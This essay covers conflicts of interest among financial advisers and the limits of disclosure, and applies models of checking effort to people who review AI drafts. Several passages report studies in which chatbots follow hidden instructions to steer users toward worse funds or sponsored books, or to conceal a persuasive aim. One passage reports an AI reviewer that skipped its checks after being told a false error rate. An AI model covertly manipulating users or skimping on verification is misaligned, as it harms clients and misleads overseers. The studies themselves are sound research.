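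Firms do punish misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed it had left their jobs within a year, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who lost their jobs found new ones in the industry within a year. In *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct*, Matvos and Seru (2019) estimate that roughly 75% of offenders were still working in the industry the following year. Those who moved tended to join firms that paid less, employed more advisers with misconduct records and were more tolerant of new offences. Such firms can survive because many clients don't know the records exist, although anyone can look them up online.

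An adviser who gets caught faces real consequences but usually stays in the profession, which weakens the argument that reputation alone will keep intermediaries honest. Advisers with a record of misconduct were five times as likely to offend as the average adviser, even in comparisons within the same firm, place and year. Colleagues in the same office presumably have fairly similar pay schemes, so much of that difference must come from the people themselves rather than their incentives. A firm choosing someone to review AI output should look at the person's record as well as the contract.

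### Duties and bans

Governments have tried two stronger remedies. A fiduciary duty makes it legally riskier for an intermediary to put the client second, and a ban on commissions removes the reward for doing so.

In the United States, investment advisers have a fiduciary duty to put the client first, while the brokers in these studies only had to recommend something suitable. JPMorgan's two Microsoft bonds carried the same risk, so both could be suitable for the same client, but a fiduciary duty would rule out the worse one. Egan's estimate suggests that such a duty could be worth roughly one percentage point a year to buyers of reverse convertibles if every broker obeyed it. The 2014 version put the gain at 0.8 points and noted that clients would still have to spend time and money searching for a good investment.

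A fiduciary duty is difficult to rely on because advisers may not obey it. The 2016 version of the misconduct study found the same patterns of repeat offending and rehiring among investment advisers who had a fiduciary duty, and Egan and colleagues warn that extending the duty to everyone may not be enough to deal with misconduct. Investment advisers and brokers also overlap, since about 84% of registered investment advisers were registered as brokers too. A fiduciary duty probably does more to reduce legal but self-serving recommendations than to restrain people who are already willing to break rules.

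A ban on commissions sets the left side of Inderst and Ottaviani's inequality to zero. From 2012, the United Kingdom barred advisers from taking commissions for recommending investments such as pensions, annuities and unit trusts, though not mortgages or insurance policies. The Netherlands also has a ban. Supporters cite both countries as proof that bans remove conflicts of interest, while critics say the bans created an "advice gap," in which people who can't or won't pay a fee get no advice. Oxera's *Improving consumer engagement with financial services* calls both accounts simplifications. Oxera is an economics consultancy and leans against bans, but its caution seems fair. A ban can improve advice for those who still get it and leave some others with none, and the balance depends on how many people drop out and how bad their old advice was.

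Commissions pay for advice to people whom fee-charging firms often turn away, so the worry about access is plausible. Boyson found in *The worst of both worlds* that, among large US advisory firms, about 55% of those also registered as brokers accepted clients with less than $100,000, compared with 9% of independent ones. Boyson notes that smaller independent firms are probably more willing to take such clients. The comparison between types of firm also can't show what would happen to the brokers' clients if commissions were banned.

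The theoretical case for a ban depends on what clients understand. *Regulating Financial Advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) describes a survey of 6,000 recent buyers of investments in Europe, in which more than half believed their adviser or salesperson had been completely independent. Firms can exploit such clients by offering free advice and recovering the cost through a more expensive product. Competition doesn't solve this, because a firm that charges openly for honest advice looks like a worse deal.

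Where clients do understand commissions, banning them can backfire. An adviser who earns a fixed or hourly fee and cares little about reputation has no financial reason to work hard at finding out what the client needs. A commission that depends on convincing the client may motivate some research. Inderst and Ottaviani show that the benefit of this extra information sometimes outweighs the harm from the bias that comes with it.

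Without abandoning commission, a firm can hold back part of it until the client has stayed for some time, or take it back after a complaint. *Financial Advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) also discusses generous cancellation rights, which make unsuitable sales expensive for the seller because unhappy customers leave. But these schemes work only if clients discover the mistake, and someone with the wrong pension may not find out for twenty years. The schemes also wouldn't correct an adviser's sincere belief in expensive funds. Linnainmaa and colleagues doubted that a switch to fees would improve advice for the same reason.

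### From selling products to reviewing drafts

These studies show that commissions influence which products intermediaries recommend, and Honda and colleagues' model suggests why targets would distort the process further. None of the studies observed anyone reviewing AI output, so everything below applies their findings to AI review by inference.

A reviewer who passes on a draft is usually rewarded with saved time, not a commission. The inequality now compares the value of the time saved by skipping a check with the harm to the reviewer from the errors it would have caught.

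Suppose an accountant earns a fixed fee for each tax return and uses software that gets 5% of returns wrong. Spending half an hour checking each return would catch 40% of the errors, or one error in every 50 returns. If that half hour is worth $50 to the accountant, checking pays only if each missed error would cost the accountant more than $2,500. If an error costs the client $10,000, the same check is worth $200 to the client. The accountant therefore has a reason to skip it unless clients often discover the errors and complain.

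If the software improves and is wrong only 1% of the time, a missed error would have to cost the accountant $12,500 to justify the half hour of checking. The check would then be worth only $40 to the client, so skipping it makes sense for both of them, as long as the accountant doesn't charge for the skipped check.

#### Who pays for the minutes

A reviewer paid a fixed fee per file earns less per hour the longer they spend checking. A reviewer who bills by the hour has no reason to hurry, because the client pays for the time, but earns the same whether or not they find errors. Inderst and Ottaviani see the same weakness in hourly pay for advisers. An employer pays for a salaried reviewer's time and will be tempted to limit that cost by setting a quota. Clients seldom know how their reviewer is paid, though that would be a better guide to the likely quality of the review than the reviewer's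 job title.

A pay scheme can also favour one answer by accident. Suppose an insurer pays a claims reviewer the same amount for every file, but the reviewer has to write a page of reasons to overrule the AI and only click a button to agree with it. The reviewer then earns more per minute by agreeing. The insurer could correct this by paying more for files that take longer, or by requiring the same written reasons for agreeing.

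#### What a volume target rewards

The bonus in Honda and colleagues' model favours a particular seller's product, whereas a target for files reviewed favours whichever decision is quickest, normally accepting the draft. A reviewer who is three files short of the target on Friday afternoon has a stronger reason to accept the next draft than one who met it on Thursday, even if the file is the same.

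A company that logs review times can easily test this prediction by comparing the first and last days of each pay period. If draft quality stays similar, but reviewers spend less time on drafts and overrule fewer of them just before the deadline, the target is probably lowering the catch rate. The mortgage officers' faster processing at the end of the month is a good reason to look for this pattern, but the officers were also trying to make sales, so the effect on reviewers could be weaker.

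#### When the employer sells or owns the AI

Some reviewers work for the company that sells the system they review, so every correction they make records a defect in their employer's product. The employer also sets their pay and targets, and decides how hard to look for errors they missed. In *Misselling through Agents*, firms that set their own penalties for bad sales chose a standard that was too low for society, even when they could commit to those penalties in advance. A company that sells AI together with its own human review has a similar reason to check too little, because it bears only part of the harm from errors its reviewers miss.

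Ownership doesn't always work against the client. A hospital that builds a diagnostic tool for its own patients loses no sale when a doctor overrules it, and can use the corrections to improve the tool. An insurer whose system recommends refusing claims has a stronger conflict of interest, because it saves money each time a reviewer agrees to a wrong refusal.

Inderst and Ottaviani's models also suggest where penalties would be most effective. In their work with Honda, the penalty falls on the adviser, and sellers undo it by changing the bonus. A higher penalty always leads to a stricter standard in *Misselling through Agents*, where it falls on the firm that employs the adviser and designs the pay scheme. If this holds for AI review, fining individual reviewers would achieve less than fining the company that decides how many files they must review.

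#### Paying for corrections

One alternative is to pay reviewers for the errors they find. This gives them a reason to read carefully, but also a reason to change correct drafts, and a bonus for every change could easily push the spoil rate past the break-even point. The company would have to pay only for changes that improved the draft, so a second expert would have to judge a sample of changes without knowing which version came from the AI. The company would also have to pay reviewers for correctly finding no errors. Otherwise a careful reviewer of a good system would look the same as an idle one, as with the salesperson who rightly told customers not to buy.

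## What disclosure does to the adviser and to the client

Disclosure means telling the client a fact about the advice, such as a commission or the use of AI. It is often the first remedy regulators try, and sometimes the only one, partly because telling the client about a reviewer's pay costs almost nothing. Changing how the reviewer is paid is expensive for the employer, and banning commissions upsets a whole industry.

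A disclosure protects a client only if several things go right. The adviser or the firm must disclose the conflict of interest. The client must notice the disclosure, which is unlikely if it is on page 14 of a contract, and understand that an adviser who earns more from fund A has a reason to recommend it. The client must then trust the recommendation less, and by the right amount. Finally, the client needs an alternative, such as asking another adviser or choosing a cheap default fund.

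Working out how much to discount the advice is probably the client's hardest step. Suppose an adviser in Inderst and Ottaviani's model earns $300 more for selling product A than product B, and the chance that A is the better match is spread evenly across clients from 0 to 100%. When an unbiased adviser recommends A, the client has, on average, a 75% chance of being better off with A. If a bad sale would cost the biased adviser $1,000, that chance is 67.5%, so the client should discount the recommendation a little. If a bad sale would cost only $300, the adviser recommends A to everyone, the chance is 50%, and the client should ignore the recommendation. The right discount therefore depends on how much the adviser fears a complaint and how guilty they would feel about a bad sale. A rule that makes the adviser reveal the $300 can't make them reveal either of these.

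People also adjust badly when they know which way someone wants to influence them. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high answer, or a low one. Others read that the number was random, or got a vague notice like those in brokers' small print. The students' answers shifted strongly toward the suggestions, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

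Meanwhile the adviser knows that the client has received a warning, and may change the advice.

### Jars of coins

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested both sides of this exchange by having 147 undergraduates act as advisers or clients. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely, knowing that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for each. A client then read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and estimated its value. The client earned $5 for an estimate within 50 cents of the true value, less for a larger error, and nothing if the error exceeded $5.

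In one group, advisers earned money under the same payment schedule as their clients. In the other two, advisers earned more the more their client overestimated, from $1 for an estimate slightly too high to $5.50 for one more than $5 too high. In one of these two groups, a sentence in large bold type under the suggestion disclosed how the adviser earned money. The true average value was $18.16.

| | Shared interest | Conflict, hidden | Conflict, disclosed |
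|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Client's average error in either direction | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers raised their suggestions by another $4, while the gap between suggestion and estimate grew by only about $2.50, which was not statistically significant. The increase in clients' errors was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but their loss of earnings was borderline (p = 0.052).

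One problem with the experiment is that nearly everyone underestimated the jars, so inflated advice often brought clients closer to the truth by accident. With disclosure, the average estimate was almost exactly right, but clients did worse because their individual guesses varied widely. Cain acknowledges the problem and reports a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers had better information than clients, stayed with the same client for four rounds and wrote out any disclosure by hand.

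The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with honest incentives suggested about $204,000, whether or not they disclosed their incentives. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,137, and those who disclosed it suggested $255,394. This time, clients discounted conflicted advice significantly, which tended to make their estimates more accurate. But disclosure raised the conflicted advice by about $19,000, so clients had to discount it by that much more just to offset the added exaggeration.

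Cain offers two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser expects the client to discount the number and raises it in advance to compensate. The other is moral licence, in which an adviser who would feel guilty about misleading an unsuspecting client feels it is acceptable to mislead one who has been warned. Both lead the adviser to give a higher number, so these experiments can't easily separate them.

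### A warning that works as a request

*The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, examines how disclosure affects clients. In its six experiments, clients chose between two dice, each with a list of prizes for the numbers one to six. Die A was plainly better, and 98% of people in a pilot test for the first experiment preferred it. But advisers with a conflict of interest won a prize only if the client chose die B. Some of these advisers had to disclose this in a handwritten note, and the client then decided in front of them.

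| Share of clients who chose the worse die | No disclosure | Adviser discloses in person |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 42% | 76% |
| Larger prizes, up to $50 | 30% | 75% |
| Adviser knows about a prize that the client can't see | 55% | 82% |

In the first two experiments, the clients had the full list of prizes and rated die A as more attractive, so they were not simply confused. After a disclosure, they trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to help the adviser. In the first experiment, they were also less pleased with their choice, which makes generosity an unlikely explanation. Sah and colleagues call this pressure the panhandler effect. Once both people know that the adviser gains from die B, choosing die A means openly refusing the adviser a favour.

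Several changes reduced the pressure. In the third experiment, 53% of clients chose the worse die when they learned of the conflict from the experimenters' instructions, and 75% did when the adviser disclosed it. In the fourth, the share was 77% when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, 60% when the instructions revealed it and the adviser knew that the client knew, and 43% when the adviser did not know. In the fifth, 71% of clients first chose the worse die in front of an adviser who had disclosed the conflict, but only 41% kept that choice when they could reconsider in private.

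These are improvements on disclosure in person, but perhaps not on no disclosure at all. When clients decided in private from the start, 12% chose the worse die without disclosure and 42% with it. The 43% in the best version of the fourth experiment is also about the same as the 42% without disclosure in the first, though this comparison is rough because the prizes and participants differed. Having the disclosure come from a source other than the adviser seems to have removed a harm without adding much protection.

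Someone might do a stranger a favour when a gift card is at stake but refuse when their pension is. Raising the prizes did not weaken the effect, but $50 is still far less than a pension. On the other hand, a client who has known an adviser for ten years could find it harder to refuse than these strangers did.

The first experiment also gives some evidence for moral licence. Advisers whose clients chose die B could privately pick either die for themselves. Only 33% of those with a hidden conflict picked die A, compared with 62% of those who had disclosed theirs. Those who hadn't disclosed acted as if they needed to believe in their own recommendation. Strategic exaggeration can't explain the difference, since there was no client left to influence. The second experiment showed a similar gap, 44% against 65%, but had too few advisers for it to be significant.

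### When disclosure improves advice

Other experiments are more encouraging. Sah and colleagues cite work by Bryan Church and Xi Kuang, who found in 2009 that disclosure can reduce bias if sanctions are available. Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt found in 2010 that it can also help when reputation matters and the same two people deal with each other repeatedly. Repetition alone may not be enough, because the house-price advisers kept the same client and still exaggerated more. But they had only four rounds, and their clients could not switch advisers.

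In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019), Sunita Sah found that disclosure can lead to less biased advice where a profession has a strong norm of putting clients first. Having to disclose reminds the adviser of that norm. The same disclosure can therefore make an adviser feel entitled to exaggerate or remind them not to, depending on what the profession expects.

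The most useful exception is a conflict that the adviser can refuse. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) showed advisers a grid of 900 dots and told them how many were filled in. Clients saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for estimating the number of filled dots to within ten. When every adviser had a conflict, disclosure backfired as before, raising the average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92.

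Sah and Loewenstein then let advisers choose to be paid either $5 if the client guessed accurately or $10 if the client guessed at least 100 too high.

| | No disclosure | Mandatory disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: advisers who accepted the conflict | 63% | 33% |
| Second experiment: clients with an accurate estimate | 14% | 35% |
| Third experiment: advisers who accepted the conflict | 39% | 16% |
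| Third experiment: clients with an accurate estimate | 30% | 51% |

Voluntary disclosure worked about as well in the third experiment, where clients learned if their adviser had chosen not to disclose. Every adviser who refused the conflict of interest disclosed that they had refused it. In the second experiment, most advisers who refused it gave an ethical reason, and they earned less on average than those who accepted.

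Clients benefited here without getting better at discounting biased advice, because advisers changed their behaviour before giving it. Disclosure is therefore most promising when it is required of whoever can change the arrangement. An independent adviser can turn down a commission, but a salaried reviewer of AI drafts usually can't turn down a quota. Requiring the reviewer to disclose the quota would resemble the experiments in which disclosure backfired, but requiring the employer to publish it might lead the employer to relax it.

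### Avoiding the rule instead of the conflict

The advisers in the dot experiment could accept the conflict or refuse it. Real advisers can often instead sell something that the disclosure rule does not mention.

In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2017), Santosh Anagol, Shawn Cole and Shayak Sarkar sent auditors to life-insurance agents in India. The agents overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable products that paid high commissions and were strictly worse than alternatives. When a new rule required agents to disclose their commission on one type of policy, they recommended other policies that also paid high commissions but fell outside the rule.

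The agents evidently expected disclosure to reduce their sales, or they would have had no reason to switch. In that sense the rule worked, but customers were left with expensive policies and no disclosure. A rule can prevent this only if it covers every product an adviser could easily sell instead of the one regulators are worried about.

### A chatbot with a disclosed interest

AI systems can give conflicted advice without an adviser's guilt, and they can give it to millions of people. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested whether disclosure protects people from such a system. Participants decided how much to save in each of six periods and then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. If x is the amount saved per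 period, β the purchase fee and α the final fee, the payout is

**(x − β)(1 − α) × growth of the index**

The growth term is the same for both funds, so the fees alone decide which is better. For someone saving 45 units, the first fund is better because it leaves 39.1 units after fees (43 × 0.91), while the second leaves 37.8 (39 × 0.97). For someone saving 100 units, the second is better, leaving 91.2 units against 89.2. The two funds are equal at about 66.7 units. For each person, then, one fund is worse however the market performs, but working out which one takes some arithmetic.

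A chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, received secret instructions to favour a randomly chosen fund. In one version it appeared as a neutral AI adviser. In another it belonged to the investor's bank, and investors knew that another participant, representing the bank, could earn a bonus depending on their choice. Other investors chatted with a human adviser who they knew could earn a similar bonus. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund.

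| Share choosing the better fund | Adviser promotes the worse fund | Adviser promotes the better fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 34.4% | 87.2% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 35.2% | 90.0% |
| Lay person, interest disclosed | 48.8% | 80.1% |
| Professional adviser, interest disclosed | 38.4% | 82.2% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Disclosing the bank's interest made no measurable difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the estimated benefit of disclosure was 0.8 points, with a margin of error of about eight points, so a modest protective effect is possible but a large one is unlikely.

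However, the disclosure was weak because investors did not know how large the bonus was or which fund would trigger it, so they could not tell which advice to discount. They also learned about the bonus and the bank at the same time. Some may have trusted the chatbot more because it belonged to a bank, which could have hidden a loss of trust caused by the bonus. The result is a fair test of small print saying a firm "may benefit" from a client's decision, but not of a notice that names the product and the amount.

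Lay people were clearly less persuasive than the chatbots. The evidence on professionals is weaker, because only 200 investors dealt with a professional and the advisers reported their own profession. When professionals promoted the worse fund, they did nearly as much damage as the chatbots, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Skill at the task offered little protection. Among investors who saved enough that the second fund was the better choice, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 47.9% did when the bank's chatbot promoted the other fund.

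The model could find the right answer, and did so in 99% of 1,000 trials when Greubel and colleagues asked it neutrally which fund was better. They propose a screen that blocks a recommendation of a dominated product unless the firm documents a fact about the client that reverses the ranking. A human adviser could use a calculator to apply the same test to an AI draft. This seems a better safeguard than disclosure, because it does not depend on the client noticing anything.

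### "Sponsored" labels in AI shopping

According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google put advertisements in its AI-written search summaries on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. A "Sponsored" label is more specific than the Bayreuth disclosure because the customer can see which product has a paying sponsor.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested such labels on 2,012 people who read e-books. Each picked a book from a large catalogue in which the researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the titles "sponsored." When an ordinary search page listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of participants chose one. When a chatbot was instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did. When the chatbot's users also received a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books, 55.5% did.

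The drop of 5.7 points was not statistically significant. A true reduction of ten points would still fit the data, and the two groups took part a few weeks apart. Even so, more than half of the participants chose a sponsored book after an explicit warning. The label helped people identify which books the chatbot had promoted, but their average accuracy was still only 35.1%, up from 17.9%.

The transcripts suggest why a label might do so little. The chatbots praised sponsored books, but the techniques most strongly associated with success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. A customer who discounts the praise for the labelled book has still been given an unappealing picture of the alternatives. If an intermediary passes on a shortlist from such a system, the damage may come from the descriptions of the unlabelled products.

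Choosing a book is also a matter of taste, unlike choosing a dominated fund. Participants who had used a persuasive chatbot were about as willing as the others to keep their book instead of taking $1, so many may have been happy with their choice. Salvi and colleagues therefore show that labels fail to stop chatbots from steering people, but not that the steering causes financial harm.

### "AI-assisted" and "reviewed by a professional"

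Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of notice on 1,500 British adults, who discussed a policy issue with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Without a notice, their support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent AI label, it rose by 13.1 points. But when participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim, support rose by only 6.3 points.

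The AI label had little chance of working, because at least 98% of participants in every group already knew that they were talking to a chatbot. Participants who saw the quoted instructions learned something new, and could tell in which direction to discount what the chatbot said. This result suggests that disclosure failed in the fund and book experiments partly because people learned too little from it, and that a fuller disclosure could do better. However, the chatbot experiment was about politics rather than finance, and a bank might never publish its chatbot's instructions voluntarily.

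Unlike someone chatting with a bot, a client who receives a retirement plan from a human adviser may have no idea that AI wrote the draft, so the label "AI-assisted" would be new information. The label is still hard to act on, because the client does not learn how often the system is wrong or whether its mistakes are likely to be in the tax figures or the choice of funds. A persistent client could ask the adviser which parts they recalculated or what the draft left out. The client could also ask to see the options side by side. According to its full title, *Just Ask for a Table* found that this tactic defeats sponsored recommendations in twelve language models.

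The notice could also affect the adviser. If the moral licence seen in the coin-jar experiments carries over to AI drafts, an adviser who has told the client that a machine wrote the plan may feel less obliged to check it. This is an inference, because none of these experiments measured how carefully anyone reviewed a draft after disclosing its origin.

A notice that a professional has reviewed the output pushes the client in the opposite direction, towards more trust. None of these experiments tested such a notice, and the client figures in the following example are invented, but it shows the danger. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 plans, 50 of them wrong, and clients who know that nobody has checked their plan spot 30% of the errors themselves. That leaves 35 wrong plans undetected. Now suppose a professional catches 40% of the errors but spoils 1% of the good plans, so that 39.5 wrong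 plans reach clients on average. If the notice makes clients relax and spot only 10% of the errors, about 36 remain, so a genuine review has gained them nothing. If the professional signed without reading, 45 remain, and clients would see the same notice.

Clients could tell a real review from a signature only if the notice included something that differs between them, such as the reviewer's average time per plan or their catch rate on a test. Few clients would know how much to trust a reviewer with a catch rate of 40%, but the embarrassment of publishing that figure might lead a firm to give its reviewers more time. The firm might also look for a way around the rule, as the Indian agents did. For instance, if the rule covered only investment advice, the firm could have its chatbot recommend a fund provider instead of a fund. Greubel and colleagues note that recommending a provider may not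 count as investment advice under EU law.

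## How much checking an intermediary will do

A reviewer who finds 40% of the errors in five minutes would probably find more in fifteen. The number of errors that reach the client therefore depends on how long the reviewer keeps checking.

### Checking as a search

Lijo models checking with mathematics that Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s to describe searches. Someone who looks steadily, with no idea where the target is, has the same chance of finding it in each new minute. The chance of finding an error within V minutes is then

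**1 − e^(−V/κ)**

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15.

Lijo counts all costs in minutes. Repairing an error takes R minutes, and an error that escapes costs someone c minutes later, so each error found saves c − R. When the reviewer opens a draft, the chance that it contains an error is q, and the chance of finding that error in the next minute is roughly 1/κ. That minute therefore saves about q(c − R)/κ minutes on average. Checking pays only if this is more than one minute, which means that q must be above

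**q† = κ/(c − R)**

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes, and an escaped error takes 600 minutes to correct. The threshold q† is therefore 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the AI errs less often than that, the reviewer should forward its drafts unread, though a firm would need a long run of clean audits to know that the rate was so low.

Above the threshold, the reviewer checks just long enough to bring the share of drafts with an undiscovered error down to q†. This takes κ ln(q/q†) minutes.

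| AI error rate | Minutes of checking | Catch rate | Drafts that reach the client with an AI error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

The last column stays the same until the AI is good enough to need no checking. Until then, a better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate, because the reviewer uses the whole improvement to save time. The reviewer in the table is equally skilled and conscientious in every row, so a fall in catch rate from 83% to 15% is not necessarily a sign of laziness.

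### When the client bears most of the loss

Lijo's reviewer weighs the full cost of an escaped error, no matter who pays it. A professional may feel only part of that cost. The model extends easily to this case, although Lijo's paper does not do so. If the reviewer bears only a share of the client's loss, the threshold becomes

**q† = κ/(share × c − R)**

A reviewer who bears a tenth of the loss treats a 600-minute error as a 60-minute one. The error rate above which checking is worthwhile for this reviewer rises to 5/50, or 10%. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer does no checking, and every error reaches the client.

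| Share of the loss the reviewer bears | Error rate above which checking pays | Minutes of checking at q = 5% | Drafts that reach the client with an AI error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.85% | 8.9 | 0.85% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 5.3 | 1.7% |
| 25% | 3.6% | 1.7 | 3.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 5% |

The reviewer in the bottom row is acting sensibly for themselves by skipping the check. They lose 3 minutes per draft on average (5% of 60) without it, and would lose nearly 10 minutes in all with a nine-minute check. Counting the client's losses as well, the same check would cut the average loss per draft from 30 minutes to about 14. If the reviewer's share of the loss fell below a sixtieth, they would lose less time from an escaped error than the ten minutes needed to repair it, so they would be better off not finding it.

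Reputation can increase the reviewer's share of the loss. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model firms that buy answers from AI systems and resell them. Clients leave after a wrong answer, and the firms check answers only because they fear losing future business. Reputation probably protects pension savers much less, because clients in the model notice a wrong answer immediately and savers may not.

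Making errors easier to find also helps. A software company can't change its customers' liability, but it can link every figure in the draft to its source. If the links cut κ from 5 minutes to 1, the threshold for the reviewer who bears a tenth of the loss would drop from 10% to 2%. At q = 5%, that reviewer would check for about 55 seconds and catch 60% of the errors.

### A reviewer who could do the work alone

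*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) also distinguishes the worker's losses from the institution's, and its model can use the same exponential search curve. The main difference is that the worker can do the task by hand. The worker chooses whichever option is best for them: working alone, passing on the AI's output unread, or checking it first.

This makes behaviour change more abruptly. In Lijo's model, checking time shrinks gradually to zero as the AI improves, whereas in Huang and colleagues' model, a tiny improvement in the AI can switch a worker from doing the whole task by hand to passing on the AI's output unread. A firm that tracks review times might notice a gradual decline, but it would have no warning of a sudden switch.

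Better checking skills can also make results worse. Someone who is poor at checking may sensibly do the work by hand. A little training makes using the AI worthwhile for them, but they may still miss too many errors for the institution to benefit. More training eventually fixes this. If the institution can observe checking, paying workers for it also narrows the range of cases in which AI lowers quality.

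Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to data from a clinician who read 38 medical images. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases (44.7%). With the AI's help, the clinician did so in 15 cases (39.5%) and took about a third less time. The example shows how to use the model, but a difference of two cases is not much evidence that the model is right.

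Which model fits better depends on the job. A lawyer who used to write every filing can go back to doing so, as in Huang and colleagues' model. A claims reviewer who receives whatever the insurer's system produces usually can't choose to work without it, and is closer to Lijo's reviewer.

### Believing the AI is better than it is

Over-trust means believing that the AI's error rate is lower than it is. Suppose the AI is wrong 30% of the time, and a reviewer who weighs the full loss thinks it is wrong 3% of the time. With the figures in Lijo's example, the reviewer checks for 6.3 minutes instead of 17.8, and 8.5% of drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%. Including repairs, the reviewer finishes each draft about 12 minutes sooner, and would look more productive to a manager who measured only that time. But the extra errors later add about 46 minutes per draft, for a net loss of 33.5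 minutes.

The exact figures depend on the exponential curve, but Lijo proves that for any search curve, a reviewer who believes the AI errs less often never checks more or lets fewer errors through. In the model, too much distrust does less harm than too much trust. A reviewer who thinks the AI errs ten times as often as it does wastes about 7 minutes per draft. This probably understates the harm, because the model leaves out correct drafts that a suspicious reviewer might spoil.

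Over-trust is hard to tell apart from weak incentives. A reviewer who bears a tenth of the loss checks for as long as one who bears all of it but thinks the AI errs about one-twelfth as often as it does. Telling reviewers the true error rate would correct over-trust but not weak incentives.

An experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on consultants, which Lijo re-analyses, is ambiguous in the same way. The researchers deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% were right. The consultants with GPT-4 may have trusted it too much, or they may have known it could be wrong but had too little at stake to check.

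Lijo tested over-trust directly, but in an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. It reviewed short briefs containing nine figures from company accounts and could look up each figure. In this part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer had the correct error rate, no wrong figure got through. When its instructions put the rate at 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. It corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed one, so all the uncorrected errors came from lookups it didn't make. Also telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 briefs, it noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

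People may also be slow to correct a false belief about a system. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The participants read that the AI was 96% accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to zero in the last ten, and the participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them also classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and these unaided judgements did not become less accurate. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when asked directly.

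The participants' confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI, so some may have blamed themselves for the disagreements. But everyone read the same 96% figure, so the experiment can't show how much of the problem it caused.

### Errors that leave nothing to find

The search model assumes that the error is somewhere in the draft. If the error is an omission, a reviewer has almost no chance of finding it by reading the draft, however long they spend, and the chance rises only when they start redoing the research. Williams reports that a New York judge considers such omissions a major problem with AI-generated filings, which sometimes leave out appeal-court decisions that the judge has to follow.

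Suppose a brief takes 90 minutes to produce by hand, and producing it again always reveals what the AI left out. With Lijo's figures, redoing the work is worthwhile only if the AI omits something important in more than 90/590, or about 15%, of drafts, compared with a threshold of 0.85% for errors visible in the text. If the AI left something important out of one draft in ten, even a careful reviewer who bore the entire loss would therefore not redo the work, and would miss the omissions. A reviewer who bore a tenth of the loss would never redo it, because doing so would take 90 minutes and save them at most 50.

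Williams's view that only redoing the work reveals an omission seems too strong for routine documents. An experienced adviser will notice if a retirement plan doesn't cover tax, and a checklist can help a beginner do the same. Both methods depend on knowing in advance what the draft should contain. Williams contrasts legal drafting with software that sorts a fixed collection of documents for a lawsuit, where lawyers can measure what share of the relevant documents the software missed. An open-ended legal argument has no fixed collection to check against. Omissions are therefore hardest to find when the reviewer uses the AI to supply something they don't already know, which is often the reason for using it.

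### Rare errors and fading attention

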